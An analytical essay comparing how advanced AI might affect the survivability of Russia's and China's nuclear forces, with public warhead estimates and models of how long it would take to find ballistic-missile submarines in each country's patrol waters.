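# How Russia's and China's Nuclear Forces Differ in Their Vulnerability to Advanced AI

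## What a first strike would have to destroy in each country

Russia and China both rely on the threat of a second strike, nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack, to deter a stronger rival. A counterforce strike could remove that threat by destroying a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them. No country has ever launched one against another's operational nuclear arsenal. The attacker would have to be sure of destroying almost all of the weapons, because each surviving warhead could destroy a city.

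Several writers on AI and security ask whether advanced AI could give an attacker, mostly assumed to be the United States, that assurance. They often discuss U.S. rivals together, but Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China and twice as many missile submarines, and it keeps many of its missiles ready to fire within minutes. China has more missile silos and stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. An attacker with very good AI would face a different problem in each country and would probably not solve both in the same year.

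### Three ways to defeat retaliation

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker can destroy all the weapons at roughly the same time. It can disable the sensors, command posts and communication links that a government uses to decide on retaliation and order it. Or it can intercept the missiles after launch. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, adds a route that involves no weapons, in which the attacker reduces the rival's power in steps too small to justify a nuclear reply, or manipulates its leaders into holding fire. If this route worked, it would work against any arsenal, so it has little bearing on how the Russian and Chinese forces differ.

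AI could help most directly with finding the weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite pictures, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can digest. Machine learning could sort through this material to narrow down the position of a road-mobile launcher, a heavy vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and can leave its garrison to hide. In most unclassified models, the attacker blankets the search area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area would use up less of its limited supply. The targets at sea are SSBNs, nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. Software could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites, and autonomous underwater vehicles could then follow a submarine, though how well this works depends on how noisy the submarine is and where it patrols.

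Whether an attacker could stop the launch order is harder to assess from outside. AI might speed up cyber operations or help to track mobile and airborne command posts. It would help much less against a bunker 700 metres underground, which an attacker may be unable to destroy even knowing its exact location. Nobody can rehearse a cyberattack on a real nuclear command network, because the rehearsal would look like the start of a war. Russia also built a system during the Cold War, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed the national leadership.

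AI could aid interception by predicting trajectories and helping to tell warheads from decoys. The data for training it to tell them apart would come largely from the adversary's missile tests, which the adversary can stage to mislead.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a counterforce strike has always been physically possible but too expensive at the necessary scale. By the mid-2030s, he writes, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to counter a weapon divided by what the other side spent on it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 and the defender can't afford to keep up. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the ratio is 0.1 and it makes sense to keep building interceptors.

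But that example needs the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall brings it to $1 million, where neither side has a cost advantage. Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold fall is also weaker than it looks. It comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, the 31 to 51 per cent they now spend on production and launch would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving has to come from factories and purchased parts. Pimpale argues that it can, because a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. His date depends a good deal on this argument.

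### The erosion date

A country's erosion date is the year from which an attacker could expect to destroy or intercept nearly all of its nuclear weapons. The date is specific to each pair of attacker and defender, since the attacker's forces matter as much as the defender's.

Pimpale lists several things an attacker must do at once. It must prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. It must also destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that are still launched, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Failure at one task can undo success at the others, so the part of the force that stays survivable longest sets the erosion date. If a hypothetical country's silos became vulnerable in 2030, its mobile launchers in 2036 and its submarines in 2045, its erosion date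 would be 2045 at the earliest. Evidence that AI can find mobile launchers is therefore not enough to show that it can disarm a country that has them.

The date could fall later than 2045, because the separate attacks all have to succeed on the same day. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of eliminating each of four parts of a force, it would have only about a 66 per cent chance of eliminating all four. Missile defence pushes the date earlier. The attacker ultimately cares about leakage, the warheads that survive a first strike and also get past missile defences, so good interceptors would make up for some misses on the ground.

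The timing of the attack also matters. In peacetime, when forces are on day-to-day alert, most mobile forces are at base, but in a crisis, on raised alert, they have dispersed. A country's erosion date can therefore be much earlier for a surprise attack than for an attack during a crisis.

### The two forces in 2026

The fullest public counts come from the Nuclear Notebook, a series by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. The figures below are from tables in two of its papers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists: *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the Russian force as of March 2026, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same team. The silo and mobile totals are sums of the entries for each missile type. An ICBM is a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile, fired from a silo or a vehicle.

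| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | about 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| ICBM silos | 126 | 343, not all with missiles |
| Road-mobile ICBM launchers | 198 | 132 |
| Warheads for ICBMs | 1,092 (about 892 deployed) | 409 |
| SSBNs | 13, with 208 missiles | 6, with 72 missiles |
| Warheads for SSBNs | 928 (about 704 deployed) | 72 |
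| Nuclear bombers | about 60 | about 20 |
| Warheads for bombers | 586 (about 200 at bomber bases) | 20 |
| Warheads for shorter-range forces | about 1,794 | about 100 |

The Chinese entries leave out 19 warheads that the team assigns to launchers still on the way.

China has 475 ICBM launchers, more than Russia's 324 armed ICBMs, but Kristensen and colleagues think that a little over 300 of the 475 may have missiles. The launchers include 343 silos, 23 for the old liquid-fuelled DF-5 and 320 for solid-fuelled missiles in three new desert fields. The team estimates that those 320 silos have only 150 warheads so far. The figure of 350 Chinese silos that often appears in print covers only new construction. It includes the 320 and 30 more for the DF-5, some of them unfinished.

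Many Russian missiles carry MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target, so Russia deploys more warheads than China on fewer missiles. The difference is greatest at sea, where a Russian SSBN carries about 64 warheads at present loadings and a Chinese one carries 12. (Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200, well above either figure.) An attacker who learned to find every submarine could destroy about two-fifths of Russia's deployed warheads but less than an eighth of China's stockpile, because more than four-fifths of Chinese warheads are for land-based missiles.

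The last row of the table covers China's 100 or so shorter-range warheads, which belong to the DF-26, a road-mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. The DF-26 can reach Guam and American bases in Northeast Asia but not the continental United States, so whether a first strike would have to destroy it depends on how much the attacker minds losing those bases, and perhaps allied cities. China has about 300 DF-26 launchers. The Notebook assumes that a third of them have a nuclear role, but an attacker who could not tell which third would have to hunt them all.

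### Readiness in peacetime

Russia keeps its silo-based and submarine-based strategic missiles armed and ready to launch within minutes. It normally stores warheads for shorter-range weapons apart from their launchers, and its bombers do not carry nuclear weapons day to day. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

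China, by contrast, has historically kept its warheads and missiles apart, to be paired only in preparation for retaliation, according to the think tank CSIS in *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* attributes this to the leadership's wish for tight political control, even though it made the arsenal less survivable. The Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission must both agree before anyone can put nuclear weapons on alert.

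A mated warhead is one already installed on its missile. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had up to 34 warheads with operational forces in January 2026, compared with 24 a year earlier. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain. It rests partly on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry armed missiles.

In theory, China would be much more vulnerable than Russia to a surprise attack. Its warheads would be in a central depot and several regional stores, and an attacker who destroyed those would disarm China's missiles without having to locate them. Kristensen and colleagues do not think a war is likely to start this way. They expect a period of tension or conventional fighting first, long enough for China to mate its warheads to the missiles, and they consider it impossible to stop every missile when the launchers are in tunnels scattered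 across large mountain areas. That seems right for present technology, but it may not hold in the future. Mating takes time and requires moving the warheads, and surveillance good enough to follow launchers might also detect warheads on their way to them.

The gap in readiness may also be closing. Chinese missile brigades now run drills in which one battalion stands ready to launch rapidly, and the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) judges that China is likely adopting what Chinese writers call early warning counterstrike, which is roughly launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda, however, have found no public evidence that the missiles in the silos have warheads on them. President Xi Jinping has purged the Rocket Force,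 which runs the land-based missiles, and if he distrusts its officers, he may not want to give them live warheads in peacetime.

### How far to trust the numbers

The Russian figures used to rest on official data. Under New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, the two sides exchanged counts, and analysts could work backwards from the totals. The last Russian count, from September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 launchers. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in their estimates to decline over time. (Their deployed total is higher than the treaty's partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while they count the weapons stored at bomber bases.)

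US Strategic Command provided one new check on the Notebook's figures in March 2026, when it published its own estimate of the Russian arsenal, the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. It estimated about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them strategic and up to 2,000 for shorter-range forces. The strategic figure nearly matches the Notebook's 2,606. The Notebook's figure for shorter-range forces is lower, at 1,794, but its team has low confidence in that estimate. An error of 200 there would hardly change what an attacker had to do.

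The uncertainty is greater for China. In December 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the Pentagon's finding that the stockpile was still in the low 600s, after growing by about 100 warheads a year since 2020. The Notebook's estimate of 620 is not fully independent, because it relies on the Pentagon's for the loading of China's new silos, which matters most for readiness. Kristensen and colleagues say they can get above 600 from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to those silos, and they have found no widespread loading of missiles there in commercial satellite images, though it may have happened unseen.

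Some critics think both are far too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, finds it absurd that warhead production would slow while China fills silos. He notes that the Pentagon credits China with 550 ICBM launchers and 400 missiles, and takes "more than 100" loaded silos to mean closer to 150. In a companion piece, *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, he cites analyst Richard Fisher's projection that China will have 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035, well above Russia's stockpile today.

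Schneider has a point that the Pentagon has underestimated China's buildup. In 2020 it expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s, to double within a decade, but by its own later figures the stockpile nearly tripled in about four years. American agencies have also overestimated China's arsenal. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, a level China has still not reached. Schneider offers no evidence for his suspicion that Chinese disinformation or "deep state" analysis shaped the 2025 report. Some of what he finds missing is absent because the Pentagon changed the format to concentrate on new information, as Korda (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*.

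Fisher's projection also needs a great deal of fissile material, as Schneider concedes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that this could support roughly 1,000 warheads by about 2030, and that adding more than 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026), who works from Chinese-language sources, considers fissile material a weaker constraint than people often assume, but he accepts the current figure of 620 warheads and rules out parity with the United States. He argues that fear of American counterforce and missile defences drives the buildup, and that its eventual size will depend heavily on what the United States builds. A forecast that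 assumes the attacker's AI improves each year while China stays at 620 warheads omits China's reaction to American capabilities.

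## Ballistic-missile submarines and their protected waters

An SSBN is easy to find in port, but once submerged it is harder to find than any other nuclear weapon. Most analysts therefore expect submarines to be the last part of a nuclear force to become vulnerable. They base this mainly on American submarines, which are extremely quiet and can hide almost anywhere in two oceans. Russian and Chinese SSBNs stay close to home, and the Chinese ones are probably much louder than the Russian ones, so the expectation could be right for Russia but wrong for China.

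### How a navy finds a submarine

To find an SSBN, a searcher has to pick up a signal (detection), work out where it came from (localization), and determine whether the source is an SSBN or something else, such as a freighter or a decoy. The searcher then has to keep a running estimate of the boat's position (tracking), possibly for weeks. An attacker planning a first strike has to do this for every SSBN at sea at the same time, because a boat that it found last week and has since lost can still retaliate.

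Navies rely mostly on passive sonar, listening with underwater microphones for a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so a searcher that wants to stay hidden has to use passive sonar.

The range of passive sonar depends on how loud the submarine is and on the sea around it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reproduces Chinese navy researchers' estimates of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. The estimated detection range of a large array of microphones on the seabed is 5 to 63 kilometres for a slow submarine and 50 to 90 kilometres for a fast one. For an array towed behind a ship, the estimated range is about 6 kilometres for a slow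 submarine.

The estimates vary so much partly because underwater sound conditions vary with season and location. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. On the underwater slope east of Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken the sound that reaches a listener by 20 to 30 decibels (a factor of 100 to 1,000). Warming may make listening even harder. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled sound in warmer seas and found that detection ranges shrank in most of the areas studied.

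The searcher also has to decide how sensitive to make the software. If it is too sensitive, it will raise many false alarms, because the sea is noisy and contains very few submarines, but if it is not sensitive enough, it will miss real ones. A tracking program can then string several false alarms together into the path of a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick notes that past a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power.

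AI mainly improves the detection and identification of submarines. A neural network trained on recordings can recognise a submarine from faint sounds that older software would classify as noise, but only if those sounds reach the microphone. Fewer mistakes in detection and identification also make tracking easier.

### How long a search would take

Stefanick, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, gives an example in which ten US attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, search for five SSBNs in about 3 million square kilometres of water. That is his rough figure for Russia's patrol areas and also for China's. He assumes the attack submarines know in advance which fifth of the area each SSBN is in, so two of them search each fifth. He also assumes that they move at 10 kilometres an hour to stay quiet, detect every SSBN within 10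 kilometres, never raise a false alarm and meet no interference. Each attack submarine sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, or 4,800 square kilometres a day, so a pair covers its 600,000 square kilometres in 63 days.

If the SSBNs stayed still, the search would end there. But a moving SSBN can enter water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of having found any one SSBN after *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63). This reaches 95 per cent only after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent (0.95 to the fifth power) after 180.

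The example favors the attacker, but it uses the same area and detection range for Russia and China. The table below keeps the ten attack submarines and their speed but changes the other inputs. The top row is Stefanick's result, and the other rows scale it.

| Case | Detection range | Area | Days to reach a 95 per cent chance for each SSBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefanick's example | 10 km | 3 million km² | about 180 |
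| Quieter SSBNs | 5 km | 3 million km² | about 360 |
| Louder SSBNs, or better sonar processing | 20 km | 3 million km² | about 90 |
| SSBNs confined to the Yellow Sea and the Bohai | 10 km | 440,000 km² | about 25 |
| The same, with poor listening conditions | 5 km | 440,000 km² | about 50 |

Even the shortest of these searches would take far too long for a surprise attack. The searchers would also have to keep following each SSBN they found until they had found the last one. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so a vessel can use it to follow an SSBN only if the vessel is quieter than the SSBN and can move faster without giving itself away.

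An attacker could avoid having to search for SSBNs by waiting outside port and following each one from the start of its patrol. Stefanick considers this the most plausible option. Trailing the SSBNs would occupy a large share of the American attack submarines, which numbered 50 in 2022, and would have to begin in peacetime. The defender also knows where the attacker's submarines are likely to wait.

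### The boats

Russia's SSBNs are Soviet-era Delta IVs and the newer Boreis that are replacing them. The US Office of Naval Intelligence has assessed the Borei as only slightly louder than the Severodvinsk, a modern Russian attack submarine. In 2021 the head of US Northern Command described such attack submarines as "very quiet, nearly on par" with American ones. Stefanick infers that the Borei may be close to American standards of quietness. Two official remarks are weak support for this inference, and neither covers the Delta IVs, but nothing public contradicts it.

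All six Chinese SSBNs are Type 094s. A widely repeated estimate puts the early ones at two orders of magnitude louder than the quietest American and Russian boats. If that means a hundred times the sound power, the gap is 20 decibels. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so a listener could hear such a boat from ten times as far away. Sound spreads less evenly in real seas, and the seasonal change in the South China Sea's background noise is as large as the 20-decibel gap.

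Other evidence on the Type 094's noise is mixed. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence ranked it as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which were roughly as loud as the American Los Angeles class. A Chinese source from the early 2000s described the Type 094 as being as loud as the Los Angeles class. China has since built a modified version, the Type 094A, which Chinese sources describe as quieter. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the boats were not loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. He recommended following every one of them continuously from port.

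Kristensen and colleagues report that China is building more Type 094s and a new class, the Type 096. Nobody outside China knows how quiet the Type 096 will be. Stefanick thinks it reasonable to expect China to succeed at quieting submarines as it did with jet engines, which it struggled to make for years before concentrated effort produced results. American officials have said that Russia is sharing submarine technology with China in return for help during the war in Ukraine, though they have given few details. If the Type 096 is as quiet as Russia's Borei, the difference in noise between the two countries' submarines would largely disappear, but China would still have a problem of geography.

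### The waters

Both countries keep their ballistic-missile submarines in bastions, sea areas near home that they guard with ships, aircraft and sensors. Russia has two, and the northern one, in the Barents and Kara Seas, covers more than 1.5 million square kilometres and opens onto the Arctic Ocean. Washington is about 6,800 kilometres from the Barents Sea, and Russian submarine missiles can fly more than 8,000 kilometres, so the submarines never have to pass the sensors that Norway operates in the Norwegian Sea. They can also go under the Arctic ice, as one Borei-class submarine did for two months in 2016. The ice stops aircraft from dropping listening buoys and hides any surface disturbance that a satellite might detect, though an American attack submarine can follow underneath.

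Russia's other bastion is the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan. It is about as large as the northern bastion, averages more than 800 metres deep, and has up to a million square kilometres of ice in winter. Russian territory encloses most of it. However, the Pacific SSBNs are based outside it, on the ocean side of the Kamchatka Peninsula, and have to travel some 850 kilometres down the coast before they can enter between the Kuril Islands. An attack submarine could begin following them on the way.

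The main change in the north is a political one, Finland's entry into NATO. The bases that support the northern SSBNs are now within 200 kilometres of alliance territory, and Finland lets American surveillance aircraft collect intelligence on Russia from its airspace. These flights could show when a submarine leaves port but would not reveal where it went after diving.

China's main SSBN base is on the southern tip of Hainan island, less than three days' slow sailing from the deep part of the South China Sea. This basin covers roughly a million square kilometres and is several thousand metres deep in places, and heavy shipping overhead masks a submarine's noise. It is a good hiding place in many ways, but it is too far from the United States.

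Published estimates put the range of China's newest submarine missile, the JL-3, at about 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres. Seattle is about 11,000 kilometres from Hainan and a little over 10,000 from the northeastern corner of the South China Sea. These distances do not support Stefanick's claim that a 10,000-kilometre missile could reach much of the western United States from there. A JL-3 fired from nearly anywhere in the South China Sea would fall short of the contiguous United States, though it could reach Alaska and Guam.

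The Pentagon says the JL-3 can hit the continental United States from China's coastal waters, and this is true of the waters farther north. The Bohai, a gulf on China's northern coast, is about 8,600 kilometres from Seattle, 9,400 from San Francisco and 9,900 from Los Angeles. From there, the JL-3 can reach only the northwestern United States at the lower estimate of its range, but most of the west coast at the higher estimate.

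But the Bohai is a poor place to hide a submarine. Its average depth is 18 metres, and an SSBN is about 13 metres from top to bottom. Parts of it are between 25 and 50 metres deep, but a nuclear submarine also has to keep its cooling-water intakes clear of the mud. The Yellow Sea, just outside, averages 44 metres. Ice forms in the north of the Bohai every winter, but it is at most 40 centimetres thick and does not cover the whole gulf. A submarine from Hainan would also need about two weeks at slow speed to reach the Bohai, through some of the busiest shipping lanes in the world.

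Submarines carrying the older JL-2 are more exposed, because they would have to go out into the Pacific to threaten the continental United States. Kristensen and colleagues report that China fired what they believe was a JL-2 from a submarine on 6 July 2026 and that it flew more than 7,200 kilometres, its full range. To reach the Pacific, a submarine would have to pass through straits where the United States and Japan have sensors. Nautilus Institute's *US-China ASW Calculus in the South China Sea* gives a Chinese SSBN a low chance of getting past this "fish-hook" line undetected. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that watching a choke point takes fewer sensors than watching an open ocean.

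China therefore has to choose between deep water where its missiles are out of range of their targets, shallow water where they are within range, and the open Pacific beyond the straits. Russia does not face this choice. The bottom two rows of the table cover Chinese SSBNs that have gone north to be within range, where the attacker has to search about a seventh of the area Stefanick assumes. A missile with a few thousand kilometres more range would let these submarines stay in the South China Sea, and he expects China to have something like it within 20 years.

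### Why a bastion protects boats as well as confining them

American SSBNs have at least ten times as much ocean to hide in as Russian or Chinese ones do. A navy that keeps its SSBNs in a bastion gives up room to hide, and the attacker knows roughly where to look. In return, the navy can hunt the forces searching for them.

An American attack submarine searching a bastion risks detection by the many hostile sensors there. Stefanick treats this as a race between two random searches. If the defender has a chance *a* per day of detecting the attack submarine, and the attack submarine has a small chance *b* per day of detecting the SSBN, the defender wins the race with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is three times *b*, that probability is 75 per cent. The defender can raise *a* by adding sensors, which is much cheaper close to home, where cables can supply power and carry data ashore. It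 can also use active sonar freely because it doesn't need to hide.

If the attack submarine finds the SSBN first and starts to follow it, the SSBN can lead it over a field of sensors, even if the SSBN's captain doesn't know the submarine is there. Cold War analysts called this delousing. Minefields and decoys add to the attack submarine's problems. A decoy can be as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a real SSBN. In shallow water, it is hard to tell the two apart at long range because the higher frequencies that would reveal the difference fade first.

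Russia appears to be further along with such defences in the north than in the Pacific. Its Harmony project reportedly places listening stations on the seabed, with a control centre on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises the Surrogat, an underwater drone with a range of about 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine, though its advertised features are weak evidence of how well it works. But the northern bastion's perimeter is 2,400 kilometres long, far too long to seal, and the Russian navy's main submarine-hunting aircraft was designed in the 1960s.

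China has more ships and aircraft than Russia to spare for protecting its ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs). It has about 40 destroyers and 40 frigates with some ability to hunt submarines, and in 2017 it announced an underwater surveillance network for the South and East China Seas costing about $300 million. Erickson's *Statement for the Record* (2026) to a US congressional commission calls China's anti-submarine capabilities uneven but improving, and describes a layered detection system taking shape inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Guarding SSBNs still ties up forces that China would want elsewhere in a war over Taiwan, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warned. The United States faces a similar tradeoff, because any attack submarine following an SSBN is unavailable to sink an invasion fleet.

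Soviet bastions failed to keep out American attack submarines in the 1980s, according to CSBA's *Is America’s Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, and the Soviet navy responded by keeping its best attack submarines at home as guards. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said of Soviet submarines that his staff could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". American submarines were then far quieter than Soviet ones, and the United States had almost twice as many of them as it did in 2022. Soviet submarines grew quieter towards the end of the Cold War, which made them much harder to keep tracking.

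Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over either country. His case is persuasive for Russia but less so for China, because his evidence on the Type 094 is compatible with a large American lead today. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* argues that China's bastions would protect its louder boats no better than the Soviet bastions protected Soviet boats. Some Chinese officers seem to share the worry. The Maritime Executive's *China is Preparing to Counter U.S. Submarine Surveillance System* describes an article in which a Chinese naval captain and his coauthors write that the American undersea network undermines their country's deterrent and exposes it to sudden attack. Officers seeking money to counter this threat have a reason to stress it, but they also know how loud their submarines are.

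### Two forecasts of survival

Stefanick concludes that SSBNs will remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond, to at least 2045. He considers American SSBNs at sea essentially invulnerable. Russian boats are already fairly hard to follow covertly, he writes, and a moderate number of attack submarines is unlikely to eliminate them in a long conflict. His assessment of China's boats is more conditional. Finding them would probably take many months if nobody has followed them from port, but their survival depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States can spare from a conventional war.

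He finds that neural networks do best on sonar when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, but that they still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the background. He expects AI to help the defender more than the intruder, because the defender has far better training data. Its fixed sensors in a bastion record the same patch of sea for years, and it knows which of its own vessels passed by and when. AI could also generate more convincing decoys, though a simple recording already works fairly well.

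Part of this argument assumes that the two sides are roughly matched, which AI could change. Stefanick expects sensors and data processing to improve in parallel in the United States, Russia and China, and he compares the costs of attack and defence assuming that both sides spend roughly similar amounts. Pimpale and others worry about scenarios in which the attacker is well ahead in AI and has much cheaper hardware. The defender would still have the advantages of nearby shores and fixed cables, but it might not have the better software, or enough sensors to outmatch the attacker in home waters.

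*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026, *International Security*) assesses threats to SSBNs by technology rather than by country. Sanchez explained in a seminar at MIT that he surveyed the technologies analysts cite most often and made order-of-magnitude estimates of what each could add. He finds that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors would not help because they do not address what currently limits detection. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what looks plausible. Only AI applied to passive sonar brings a real gain, which he judges evolutionary rather than revolutionary. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to SSBNs will emerge in the coming decades.

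In the search example, an evolutionary gain might be an algorithm that recognises a signal four times weaker than today's software can, an improvement of 6 decibels. Under the same simple rule for how sound spreads, it would double the detection range and cut the search from 180 days to 90. Cutting it to 18 days would take ten times the range, or a revolutionary gain of 20 decibels. The reported difference in noise between an early Type 094 and the quietest submarines is also 20 decibels, so a loud submarine can help the attacker as much as that gain in signal processing would.

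Sanchez's conclusion may not cover China's current submarines. A summary of his article from Harvard's Belfer Center limits the finding to SSBN forces that are "currently survivable". In his seminar abstract, he gives two reasons why analysts have considered SSBNs safe: their signatures are weak, and they can threaten an adversary from a large area of sea. Russia's Boreis seem to meet the first condition. They also meet the second well enough, because although their patrol area is smaller than that of American boats, ice and defences help protect them. Early Type 094s may fail the first condition, and with the JL-3 they largely fail the second, at least as a threat to the continental United States. Sanchez's finding that new technology will add little to the threat therefore does not show that China's boats are safe, because older technology may already be enough to find some of them. It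 does suggest that a quieter Chinese submarine with a longer-range missile would be hard to find for a long time.

Both authors work from unclassified material. During the Cold War, outsiders did not know how well the US Navy was tracking Soviet SSBNs, and they might not know how well it tracks Russian ones now. This is a stronger reason to doubt the authors' conclusions about the older, louder boats than about the Boreis.

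### Satellites, lasers and drones

Some forecasters disagree. David Stupples, an engineering professor quoted by Asia Times, thinks AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, as radar did for the skies. A moving submarine disturbs the water, and the disturbance can spread to the surface, where satellite radar can sometimes detect it through cloud and at night. AI could plausibly help separate these traces from ordinary waves.

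The trace is strongest when a submarine is fast and shallow, and an SSBN on patrol is normally slow and deep. In simulations by Chinese researchers, the chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, the wind is strong, or the radar is distant. Stefanick finds no evidence that satellite radar can reliably detect deep, slow SSBNs without many false alarms. He thinks radar drones might help China find American attack submarines in the Yellow Sea, because they would have to stay near the surface there. China's own SSBNs would have to do the same in 44 metres of water, though they could go slowly. The wakes of hundreds of ships would make a submarine's trace harder to pick out, but satellite radar still has a better chance there than in any other bastion.

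Detecting submarines with lidar, which sends laser pulses into the water and measures the reflected light, is harder. A satellite in low orbit covers about 7 kilometres a second. To land three pulses on a hull 10 metres wide, it would have to fire about 2,000 times a second. At roughly one joule per pulse, that would require a laser running continuously at about 2 kilowatts. Clouds, which cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time, would still block it. Anything else 10 metres across would also look like a submarine, though AI could help a little in telling them apart.

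Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull from about a kilometre away. The hull's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor would need to be 216 times as sensitive to work at 6 kilometres, the range some people claim for new quantum devices. A sensor that sensitive would also be easy to fool with a magnetic decoy. Such sensors would be more useful at a choke point or around a bastion than for searching a whole sea.

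Underwater drones are the most serious of these challenges, because AI could make them smarter and cheaper. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones will eventually be able to track American SSBNs. It says an SSBN would struggle to hear a small, slow drone and would reveal its own position if it used active sonar to look for one. This seems right about a single encounter, but following the SSBN afterwards is harder. A Chinese study put the range of a large drone with an experimental hydrogen-oxygen power source at about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which is some 12 days of travel, while an SSBN can stay at sea for two months.

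Several drones could work in relay, but the next one must be nearby when the first runs low on power, and that location can't be known in advance. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal each other over 10 kilometres, a generous range that would require a loud signal. Spacing them that far apart across 10 million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 100,000 drones, not counting those in transit or repair. At the same spacing, the 3 million square kilometres of a Russian or Chinese patrol area would take 30,000, and the Yellow Sea and Bohai together about 4,400.

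The last number is conceivable if AI cuts the cost of military hardware as much as Pimpale expects. But the drones would have to operate for months in crowded, shallow waters that China watches more closely than almost any others, while sending loud signals to one another. China would find some of them, probably long before a war, and would know what they were for. An attacker could accept heavy losses of cheap drones, but it could hardly keep the programme secret, and China could respond with nets, mines or its own drones, or move its submarines.

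### Boats at sea on an ordinary day

Neither government says how many SSBNs it has on patrol. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that China had probably begun near-continuous patrols with its six boats, which would mean about one at sea most of the time. Kristensen and colleagues call the patrols intermittent, so on some days none may be at sea. No comparable public estimate exists for Russia. As an illustration, if each of its 13 boats made one two-month patrol a year, about two would be at sea on an average day, perhaps in different oceans.

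These small numbers make China's SSBNs easier to track. Stefanick's ten attack submarines need half a year to find five SSBNs that have already dispersed, but the United States could assign several attack submarines to follow a single Chinese boat from Hainan and still have plenty for other work. The boats left in port would be exposed. China has a tunnel at Hainan for hiding submarines, but how strong an attack it could withstand is not public. If the Type 094 is as loud as pessimists believe, an attacker might therefore already be able to destroy China's SSBNs in a surprise strike. Russia's boats on patrol are quieter and better placed, and one that escaped would carry about five times as many warheads as a Chinese boat.

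In a crisis, both countries could send more boats to sea. China would still have at most six there, fewer if some were in repair, and those within range of the continental United States would be in shallow water or beyond the straits. Russia could disperse its fleet, with several quiet boats in each of two large bastions that are partly under ice. Stefanick's forecast of survival into the 2040s is most convincing for a fleet dispersed this way, but even then it assumes that Russia's sensors and decoys keep pace with an attacker's AI.

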